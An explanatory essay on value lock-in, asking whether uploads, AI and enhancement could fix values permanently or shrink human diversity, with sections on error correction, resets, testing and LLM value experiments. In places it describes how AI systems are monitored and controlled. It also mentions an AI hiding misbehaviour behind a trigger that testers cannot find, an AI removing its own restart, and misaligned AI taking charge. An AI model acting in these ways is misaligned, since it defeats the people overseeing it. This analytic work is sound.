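# Could digital minds and human enhancement fix values permanently or reduce human diversity?

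## Digital minds, enhancement and the meaning of lock-in

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. It could be a copy of a particular person's brain, known as an upload or whole-brain emulation, or an artificial intelligence built without copying anyone. Human enhancement means changing the body or mind to raise its capacities above the ordinary range, rather than to treat disease. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of body, mind and lifespan. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), the biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957.

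Philosophers are interested in digital minds and human enhancement partly because of how they could affect values, meaning the preferences, desires and moral convictions that guide what people do. Values have rarely stayed the same for long. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this is because people who wanted to control the future died, could not precisely determine what the next generation would care about, and could not found institutions that would reliably serve their goals after their deaths. A digital mind need not age, and its makers may be able to choose what it wants. Some writers conclude that one set of values could last indefinitely. Others expect competition among copied minds to leave only a few types, and still others expect far more variety than exists now.

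### Uploads in 2026

Bostrom describes uploading in three steps. First, a machine scans a brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it through powerful microscopes. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and adds a model of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a large computer runs the resulting model. If this works, the person's memory and personality continue as software, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have survived.

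A computer model can resemble a person without being an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A "simulation" only has to match the outputs. One example it gives is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would copy the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. It would also have little besides the diarist's recorded opinions to go on when answering new moral questions, and a mind meant to carry someone's values into the distant future would face many of those.

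By that standard, the field has got about as far as mapping insect brains. In September 2026 a consortium led by the Janelia Research Campus in the United States published the complete connectome, or wiring diagram, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). AI did much of the tracing, but the job still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many.

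The cost of reconstructing neurons started very high but is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was $16,500 per neuron in the original map of the worm *C. elegans* and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. The checking figure already looks too high, because newer AI methods have cut that cost to about the level of the imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections was also a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers had fully checked only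 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Mapping a brain's wiring may turn out to be easier than learning what its neurons do. A connectome shows which neurons connect but leaves open much of how they act on one another. Researchers find that out by recording living brains, and the best recordings so far cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's nervous system at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep such recordings of whole mammalian brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Uploading a person would therefore require inferring what the neurons do from their structure, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

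A video that the company Eon Systems released in March 2026 gives a fair idea of the gap. It shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), simulated taste and touch excite a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons, wired according to a real connectome. Every 15 milliseconds the software reads the activity of a few output neurons and passes it to controllers that engineers had already trained to move like a fly. Vision hardly affects the behaviour yet. The company says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. For questions about values, these omissions matter more than the pre-trained movement, because an animal's wants depend on such states and a model would need to learn in order to revise what it wants.

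Forecasts of when human brains could be emulated are vague. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away", while Januszewski and Jain say only that modelling one "remains out of reach". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Even if the plan succeeds, a model that learns to predict recordings may be closer to a simulation than to an emulation. Any date for human uploads is a guess, because nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy needs.

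### AI came first

AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. AI systems in everyday use write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and none of them required a brain scan. Holden Karnofsky expected AI to come first in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes. He thought neuroscience did not seem anywhere near ready for uploading, and that digital people could arrive within decades mainly because advanced AI might speed up research. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, also thought it plausible that emulation would follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

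So the first digital minds to exist in large numbers are more likely to be AIs than copied people. Whether today's systems are minds in the full sense, with experiences of their own, is an open question, but the answer may matter less for lock-in than one would expect. Karnofsky believes that accurate copies of people would be conscious, but points out that unconscious copies could still try to expand and preserve their values, and that their numbers and productivity would let them determine much of the future.

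The order changes the problem. Much earlier writing, including Robin Hanson's picture of an economy of copied uploads, starts from minds that were once human and brought human values with them. An AI starts with whatever its training has given it, so a good deal depends on who trains it and how well the intended values take hold. Some people also hoped that uploads might arrive in time to help, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines using them to "scale trusted human cognition" while AI grows powerful. Judging by progress on fly and mouse brains, uploads will probably arrive too late for that. They might still take part in later deliberation about values, or serve as a check on what humans actually wanted.

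### Enhancement in practice

Bostrom listed technologies that already existed in 2005 or were a few decades away, including genetic testing of embryos, genetic engineering, drugs for memory and mood, anti-ageing medicine and closer links between people and computers. Two decades later, most of what doctors offer in these areas is still treatment rather than enhancement.

Embryo screening is the closest thing to enhancement in ordinary use. During in vitro fertilisation, a clinic tests the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer. Clinics have long screened for serious single-gene diseases and abnormal numbers of chromosomes. Since about 2019, companies in the United States have also sold polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate the risk of common diseases, and some have extended them to height and intelligence.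 Screening can only pick among the embryos a couple already has. Editing an embryo's DNA could go further, but the Chinese scientist He Jiankui was widely condemned and later sentenced to prison after he announced in 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited.

So far, brain implants are medical devices. Surgeons routinely fit cochlear implants for deafness and stimulators for Parkinson's disease. Implants that read brain activity, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or speak through a computer, are still mostly in clinical trials. The company Neuralink placed its first in a human patient in January 2024. None of these devices makes a healthy mind more capable. Much longer lives are even further off, but *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes technologists who hope to keep minds going after death, with methods ranging from freezing brains in liquid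 nitrogen to augmenting living ones.

### Three definitions of lock-in

Economists speak of lock-in when a technology persists because everyone already uses it. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which appears in *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions by Formation Research. The term is harder to define when applied to a whole civilisation.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses lock-in to explain what an existential catastrophe is: "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures." Extinction, a collapse without recovery or a lasting dystopia would each do this. Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that whether a change is almost impossible depends on whose ability to make it we consider, which is often hard to settle. They define lock-in by probability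 instead. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Value lock-in is the special case in which many different values could have won out among powerful actors, but then all such actors come to hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. It must last at least millions of years, though not necessarily for ever.

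MacAskill calls their definition of "lock-in" the best he knows but finds the term awkward. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have gone another way, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect the future to be.

Suppose one person takes over the world, no longer ages, and commands police and armies of loyal machines. This ruler could call free elections at any time but will never want to. On Ord's wording, it is unclear whether this world is locked in, because change is next to impossible for the subjects but takes only a single order from the ruler. On the definition by probability, it is clearly locked in, because the long-run form of government was open before the takeover and is predictable after it. MacAskill thinks cases like this are among the central ones the term should cover, and he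 rejects a test of impossibility because of them. The takeover could easily have failed, so this is also a case of persistent path-dependence.

MacAskill's term and the definition by probability differ only for weaker influences. MacAskill asks what would follow if either the United States or China became dominant after the arrival of superintelligence. Government might later change dramatically in both cases, but which country had become dominant could still affect how things went. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the outcome moves the chance of a free society in the distant future from 50% to 60%. The future is then about as uncertain as before, so almost nothing has locked in under the definition by probability, yet there has been a lasting effect that could have gone the other way. MacAskill sees no sharp boundary between the two concepts. He thinks lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel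 and Shulman define it, is basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence, and he believes that they too regard persistent path-dependence as the central concept.

Unlike the other definitions, Ord's distinguishes values that are unlikely to change from values that cannot change. Suppose a society has argued about its values for thousands of years and will almost certainly keep them, but would still listen to a good new argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not separate this society from one that rashly fixed its first guess. Ord's does, because the thoughtful society can still change. To predict whether values will last, we should ask how probable change is, but to know whether people remain free to correct a mistake, we also need to ask whether change is possible, as Ord does.

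### Kinds of diversity, and a measure

Values can become permanent without becoming uniform. For example, a world could permanently adopt a constitution that protects thousands of ways of life. A world could also become uniform through trade and fashion, even if nothing stopped people from living differently. Value lock-in concerns only powerful actors, so everyone else could remain as diverse as before.

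Diversity also comes in several kinds, which can change independently. Genetic diversity is variation in DNA, and cognitive diversity is variation in how minds perceive, remember and reason. Cultural diversity is variation in languages, customs and institutions, and moral diversity is variation in what people think is right or worth wanting. When families from distant regions settle in one city and intermarry, their children may carry new combinations of genes while the grandparents' languages die out. Identical twins can hold opposing religious beliefs. In Karnofsky's sketch of a world with uploads, a copy at first thinks just like the person it came from, then starts to think differently as its experiences diverge. Copies of a single brain could in time disagree about a great deal.

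To say that diversity has fallen one needs a measure, and a plain count of types is a poor one, because a type with a single member counts for as much as a type with a billion. The effective number of types takes account of size. Square each type's share of the population, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two individuals, picked independently at random, belong to the same type. If 1,000 types are equally common, each has a share of 0.001, the squared shares add up to 0.001, and N is 1,000. If one type then grows to half the population and the other 999 split the rest equally, the large type adds 0.25 to the sum and the others together add about 0.00025. N falls to about 4, even though all 1,000 types still exist.

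| Share of the largest of 1,000 types (the rest are equal) | Effective number of types |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 92.5 |
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 |

Uploading makes the third row less far-fetched than it looks, because an uploaded person could be copied. Eight billion copies of one person would make up about half of a population that also included everyone now alive.

Squaring the shares gives common types most of the weight. A related measure based on entropy gives rare types more weight, and its result for the same half-and-half population is 63. A low score means that most encounters are with the same sort of mind, but other sorts may still exist and may be able to grow again. The formula also treats all types as equally different from one another, and the result depends on how minds are divided into types. For moral diversity, it may be better to weight types by their share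 of power than by their share of the population.

### Too little change, or change that nobody chose

One of two opposed fears about this subject is that change will stop. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, Karnofsky contrasts lock-in, where matters such as who rules or which religions dominate stay fixed "indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years", with dynamism, where they change over decades, centuries or millennia. He considers lock-in a frightening possibility by default. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that lock-in will be feasible, because AI systems could enforce a set of values and digital error correction could keep the record of those values intact. They say much less about how likely it is. MacAskill goes further and expects the variance in the future's value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or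 AI takeover. That figure is his personal judgement and is not derived from a model.

The other fear is of what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His precedent is the rise of agriculture, which came about through competitive pressure without anyone choosing it for humanity. Minds that can copy themselves might add to that pressure. Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle hold back such a future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. These ways of stopping runaway competition closely match three developments that MacAskill thinks could make values permanent: a global concentration of power, treaties that AI systems enforce indefinitely, and a lasting advantage for defenders.

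## How digital copying could keep values unchanged

A computer can copy a file billions of times without changing it, and a digital mind would be a kind of file. Much of the argument that values could become permanent builds on that fact. In the fullest version, *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AI systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. They assume that the institution already has more military and economic power than everyone else, so nobody can overthrow it. They still have to show that it could keep an accurate record of its values and that it could go on acting on them, which is much harder.

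### Storing values in minds

People who want to bind later generations have mostly had to do so in writing. A constitution or a scripture can last for centuries, but it covers only what its authors thought to include. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, noting that nobody can work out what its authors would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create.

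They propose storing values in whole minds instead. If uploading works, an institution could keep an upload of its founder and ask it for an opinion on each new case. Without uploads, it could keep an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant, by going through edge cases with them and studying a lot of data about them. This AI would simulate the founders rather than emulate them, and would have the same weakness as the model trained on a diary.

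Many kinds of values could be stored. The institution might exist to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons, honour a religion, or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. A few values are incompatible with the scheme, such as the belief that nobody should make values permanent.

Uploads would preserve a person's values in detail, but people care about their own happiness in particular, so copies of one person could come into conflict with each other. People's values also drift for many reasons. The paper therefore suggests that newly designed AI would probably preserve values better, assuming somebody solves the alignment problem of making an AI's goals match the ones its makers intended. According to the paper, lock-in requires solving only an easy version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and its values would only have to be close to the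 founders' values. A dominant institution could also forbid rival AI systems, which would let it use AI that was slow and expensive to check. If even this easy version proves too hard, the likely result, according to the paper, is that AI systems with unintended goals end up in charge, rather than ordinary human politics continuing.

### Copies and majority votes

Hardware makes mistakes. A cosmic ray, for example, can flip a bit in a memory chip. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one copy makes an error in another no more likely. With three copies, the majority is wrong if two or three of them are:

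3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This is 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, and the chance drops to about 0.001%. For any odd number of copies n, each wrong with probability p, the majority fails with probability

M(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 up to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. When p is 1%, each extra pair of copies makes failure between 25 and 35 times less likely.

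The same method protects a computation. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe it, drawing on work by the mathematician John von Neumann, the institution splits the computation into steps, runs each step on several machines and passes on the most common result. A longer computation has more chances to go wrong, so each step has to be more reliable. But reliability is cheap, because the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as copies are added. If a step with n copies fails with probability at most cⁿ, for some c below 1, then a computation of w steps fails with probability at most w × cⁿ. Keeping that total below a fixed limit δ takes

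n = log(w/δ) / log(1/c)

copies per step. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of w, and the whole job takes about w log w operations instead of w. Even with the very poor hardware of the example, which gets one step in a hundred wrong, the numbers stay small:

| Steps in the computation | Copies of each step that keep the risk of any wrong majority below 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 11 |
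| 1 trillion | 19 |
| 1 quintillion | 27 |

A computation a million times as long needs just eight more copies of each step. The machines that count the votes can also fail, but engineers know ways to keep such failures from spreading. Reliable storage takes even less redundancy. Error-correcting codes spread a message's information over more bits than it needs, and for long enough messages, a small constant factor of extra space can make the chance of error as low as anyone likes.

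In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data for a billion years. The reply was based on the failure rate of ordinary memory chips, about 1.5 errors per hundred billion bits per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years unchanged. If the computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, the petabyte would still end up with about a million errors. With five copies, there is a 99.99% chance of no errors.

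A meteor could destroy all the bits on one machine at once, so the institution would also keep the data at several sites. Five sites would bring the total to 25 copies. Keeping that many copies would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but a light one for the minds of a few decision-makers. Someone would also have to supply electricity and replace worn-out machines for a billion years. Local disasters are easy to notice, and the institution could restore a lost site from the others. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy.

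### Errors that all copies share

The whole calculation depends on independence. Suppose that, on top of the independent errors, there is a probability q that something changes every copy in the same way. The majority then fails with probability

F(n) = q + (1 − q) M(n)

Adding copies shrinks M(n) towards zero but leaves q alone. Here is the earlier example again, with q set at 0.1%:

| Copies | Failure with independent errors only | Failure if all copies may also shift together |
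|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |

Adding more than five copies brings almost no further benefit. Over long periods, even a small q, the chance of a shared shift, can make such a shift very likely. If q were 0.1% per century, the chance of avoiding a shared shift for a million years would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. To have a 99% chance, the institution would need to reduce q to about one in a million per century.

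Copies of a stored file rarely share errors, so they make excellent backups. A faulty update might corrupt the copies at every site at once, but natural accidents hardly ever would. Identical running minds are more likely to err together. If they all read the same persuasive but mistaken argument, they will probably all accept it, and a unanimous vote among them would not expose the mistake.

A reader in the *AGI and Lock-in* discussion illustrated the problem by imagining a civilisation that has permanently adopted the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument seems sound only because of a flaw in reasoning that all the AI systems share, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. The civilisation no longer does what its founders wanted, even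 though every stored copy is perfect. The reply largely conceded this. A civilisation that wants to go on thinking about its values can repeat the reasoning under different conditions and have many different AI systems review it, but it is an open question how reliable its thinking would then be.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that error correction can keep an AI's data intact and still leave room for its values to drift, because the AI has to learn about the world in order to act in it. Drift would be easy to prevent if an AI kept its goals separate from everything else it knew, for instance as a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. The institution could then protect the formula like any other file. (The AI would still have to interpret the formula, for example by deciding whether an upload counts as one of the "people" it mentions.) Human values, however, seem to be spread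 over many intuitions and habits of thought, and if AI values are too, any new experience might shift them.

The authors list several things that change human values, including hunger, ageing and social pressure. They suspect our values respond to these things because such responses helped our ancestors survive, in which case the designers of an AI could leave them out. People also change their values when they encounter new facts and arguments, and that is harder to leave out of a mind that needs to learn.

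### Restoring, testing and resetting

The proposed remedies allow for some drift in the values of individual AI systems. When a new or important question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind from storage, which has had no time to drift, and tells it only what it needs to judge the case. The briefing is a weak point because a slanted account could mislead even an unchanged copy, and after 10,000 years of change the briefing might have to be very long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting several copies, briefing them differently, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and having them all discuss the question.

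Everyday work needs a quicker method. An AI with a narrow task could be reset to a well-tested state at frequent intervals, before its values had time to drift. An AI doing research could not be reset so often, because research takes long stretches of accumulated thought. Under one proposal, other copies that spend far less time on the subject would approve each of the researcher's new ideas and designs. These supervisors may not follow every step, but they would only have to stop anything catastrophic. If drift is effectively random, many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds could judge the same question separately and vote.

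All of this relies on testing. Testers could run an AI through thousands of simulated situations, especially crises in which disloyalty would do the most damage. They could not simulate some situations, either because these would take years to play out or because they are easy to recognise but hard to produce. For example, the authors note that an AI could plan to misbehave only when someone shows it the factors of a very large number, which testers have no way to find. Close supervision in unprecedented situations would help, and so would tools for reading an AI's intentions from its internal computations. The authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually build highly readable AI if it were willing to pay for it.

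These measures can reduce q as well as the independent errors. A restored original has not read whatever misled the working copies, and judges with different histories are less likely to fall for the same argument. But they all descend from one mind, so each restoration also brings back any flaws in that mind. If the working copies and the original disagree about a moral question, the copies may have drifted, or they may have learned something true. Always deferring to the original would keep the values constant, including any mistakes in them.

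### Enforced constitutions and resettable communities

MacAskill uses these ideas to describe how a dominant government or company could make a constitution permanent. The government or company would train an AI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It would then either let the AI run the country or build all police and military robots to obey the constitution and consult the AI in disputes. It would store the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, in several places. From time to time, it would reload the original AI to check that the enforcers had kept their goals while learning.

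MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the United States Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court. In 1791, four years after the Constitution was drafted, Hamilton argued that it allowed a national bank and Madison argued that it didn't. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed the charter of a new one. If an institution's restored founders disagree, or if copies of one founder from different years do, the institution still has to decide which to follow.

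Two countries could use the same design to enforce a treaty. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which would take a far better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now. The technology also doesn't have to be ready at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

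Karnofsky imagines a more extreme case, a tightly controlled virtual environment inhabited by digital people, where software resets everything, or just certain properties, whenever a key feature changes. If the inhabitants began to lose faith in a ruler, for example, the software could restore them all to their state of a year before without any need for police, and they would not remember having doubted. However, the program would have to recognise that the key feature had changed. It could easily check who holds an office, but whether a society is still free or devout is a matter of interpretation, and the program's standard could be wrong. People or AI systems would also have to maintain the servers and deal with the outside world, and they would not reset along with the community. Karnofsky is "far from confident in the thinking here" and presents the reset as a vivid example of what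 might be possible, not as a forecast.

Formation Research accepts that error correction could preserve values perfectly and looks for ways to prevent this. Its researchers point out that even North Korea's regime has changed with each new leader, whereas a digital ruler would have no successors. They suggest building deliberate weaknesses into powerful AI systems, such as random noise in the weights or regular restarts, to give other people a chance to end an unwanted lock-in. A restart can either preserve a lock-in or help end it, depending on whether the AI's supporters are still in control when it comes back on. The researchers admit that noise would make an AI worse at nearly everything, and that an AI able to modify its own design could remove the restart.

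### Halting philosophy, and the authors' confidence

If nothing else works, an institution can stop its AI systems from thinking about anything that might change their values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe this as halting progress in philosophy, and they hope that few institutions would do it. A more conservative institution could halt all technological and social change. Its AI systems would meet few new situations and have little to learn, which would remove the main cause of drift. But a civilisation that halted technological change too early might never leave Earth, which the ageing Sun will eventually make uninhabitable.

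The ban on philosophy is harder to enforce than it sounds. In the *AGI and Lock-in* discussion, the reader with the pleasure example asked how it would work. Someone replied that most AI systems could do narrow jobs, a few could work on engineering, and none would be allowed to work on ethics, but added that this seemed like a bad idea. The reader doubted that engineering and philosophy could be separated so neatly, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. The reader also questioned the emphasis on feasibility. If the only workable form of lock-in threw away 99% of the future's potential value, knowing about that loss would be more important than knowing that lock-in was possible. This objection seems right, and it applies to every remedy that works by preventing thought.

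The authors also allow that institutions with very different starting values might all reach similar conclusions if they reasoned about philosophy for long enough. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could keep distinctive values for ever.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that information could be preserved and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less certain that drift could be prevented. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of change. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because total stagnation would be enough for that. They put the probability that a society could stay stable for a trillion years at 20% or more, and think it more likely than not if possible encounters with alien civilisations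 are set aside. These estimates don't cover whether anyone will build such a society.

Their firmest claim is about a civilisation that has given up growth and discovery. If a civilisation keeps learning, the strength of the argument depends on how unlikely that civilisation can make a shared shift in values, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality does not give a mind stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but people keep changing what it does, and it "consistently rots". Individual humans also change their values within a single life. Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that AI will avoid such change by keeping its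 values in a separate module, as some people expect.

The comparison with organisations is the weakest of these points. A city or a firm is immortal only in that new people keep replacing the old ones, and one reader replied under Hanson's post that firms do age, as founders leave and know-how gets lost. An institution whose staff are restored copies of the same minds would avoid those losses, but it would still be under pressure to change as its markets and competitors changed.

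Software rot is more instructive. An old program stops working because the operating system and hardware around it have changed, not because its bits have decayed. It will usually still run well on a modern computer that imitates the original machine, which is how enthusiasts play video games from the 1980s. Software rot is therefore less of a problem for Karnofsky's sealed community, where the surroundings are as fixed as the minds, than for an institution that has to operate in a changing world. Such an institution must keep updating its AI systems or they will become useless, and each update could change their values.

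Hanson is right that stability does not follow from immortality, and humans are the best evidence, because a person's values change even though the same mind persists. Defenders of lock-in can answer that nobody has ever been able to restore a person to an earlier state or consult a thousand copies of them. Stability would have to come from restoration, testing and voting, the remedies that *AGI and Lock-in* describes for minds whose values do not sit in a separate module. If values and knowledge are entangled in such minds, each time an institution resets an AI to remove drift, it also loses something the AI has learned.

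### Experiments on trained AI values

Researchers can now test some of this on language models, whose developers give them values through training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained small models on American opinion-poll questions, mixing answers typical of Democrats and of Republicans in different proportions. This produced eleven versions of one model, whose answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. The researchers then tried to remove each version's leaning by further training.

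The result depended on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, a roughly balanced set of examples removed the leaning in all eleven cases. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, balanced examples left most of the leaning in place, and undoing an extreme leaning took a clear majority of examples from the other side. When the training included a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own answers over others, there were some versions in which no mixture of opinions could restore balance.

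Liu and colleagues also trained models on the other party's answers and measured how many of the models' own answers switched sides. The share was 20% in the most stable group, whose models had leaned Republican throughout their training, and 84% in the least stable, where later training had brought a Republican leaning back to neutral. Instructing models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer changed 1–2% of the consistently Republican models' answers and 11–14% of the consistently Democratic models' answers. Values that had lasted through all of a model's training were therefore fairly hard to change by instruction, but retraining could change a good share of them.

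The experiment used small models answering poll questions, and an institution trying to preserve its values would be unlikely to train its AI on opposing ones. Still, the results support the distinction between data and values. A stored copy of the weights keeps the leaning exactly, while a copy that continues training may lose it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values early and that later training on preferences changes them little.

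The poll experiment also bears on Hanson's doubt about separate modules. Liu and colleagues had the opinionated models answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, including one of school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for political or religious opinions, but the smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings in every combination the researchers tried. If opinions affect even the answers to mathematics problems, they are probably not stored separately from other abilities. However, changing the mixture of opinions had no systematic effect on the models' general abilities, so the two are at least partly separable. The transfer itself may matter more for lock-in. AI systems that learn from one another's work could pass on a change in values without anyone mentioning values, which could cause many copies to shift together.

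A gentler test is to let models rewrite their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 an empty system prompt (the standing text that tells a model how to behave) and let them keep revising it until they chose to stop or reached a limit. Over 54 runs, the same few values kept appearing, chiefly honesty, clarity and curiosity. In one run, GPT-4o made more than a hundred revisions, and these values were still there at the end, although about 30% of the distinct words in a typical revision were new.

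This is weaker evidence of stability than it first appears, because Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved. The weights also stayed the same, so an unchanged model wrote every revision. The set-up resembles an institution that keeps going back to its original mind, so it offers some support for that remedy. It cannot show what would happen to a mind whose weights change as it learns.

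Measurements of drift can also miss a change that happens at the start. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which language models play people with assigned values and talk to one another. Only 1.9% of characters drifted with GPT-4o by the stricter of two criteria, and 6.4% with a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the population as a whole moved away from the intended mix of values. Characters meant to balance concern for survival and concern for self-expression evenly often came out more concerned with survival. The drift score compares each character's overall position with its first two conversations, so it misses characters that departed from their assigned values immediately. Similarly, if an institution checks its AI systems against a stored original that misrepresents the founders' values, the check will not detect the error, because every later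 copy can match the original exactly.

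## What happens to moral change when people stop dying

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use this case to ask how a society's values change. Supporters of the law may have changed their minds, or they may have died while younger people grew up with other views. If most moral change happens in the second way, most of it could stop if people stopped dying, even if nobody tried to make values permanent.

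On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls generational turnover "quite a big driver of dynamism to date". Digital people could end it because they need not age, and also because they might soon leave no room for newcomers. Medicine could end turnover among biological people too, but only if it made lives much longer. *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life extension* (Bostrom, 2005) describes researchers who prefer to speak of "adding life to years", meaning less illness at the end of a life of ordinary length, which would leave turnover as it is.

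### An immortal Stalin

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s or train an AI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

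The example removes two dangers to a ruler, old age and disloyal colleagues. People disagree about which matters more, and the economist Bryan Caplan stresses old age. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), a preview of his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his argument as being that totalitarian regimes have ended either through defeat in war or because a new leader relaxed the old one's rule. A dictator who never died would have no successor to do this. Caplan has estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged.

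Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. In a podcast interview published as *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he estimated that ending ageing would lengthen the average dictator's rule only from about 12 years to about 16. He took political scientists' data on national leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how factors such as age affect the risk of an event, in this case losing power. He then removed the effect of age. Dictators are most likely to lose power at the start of their rule. The risk falls as they get rid of rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. According to Sandberg, few die at home in bed, and most are brought down by powerful people around them.

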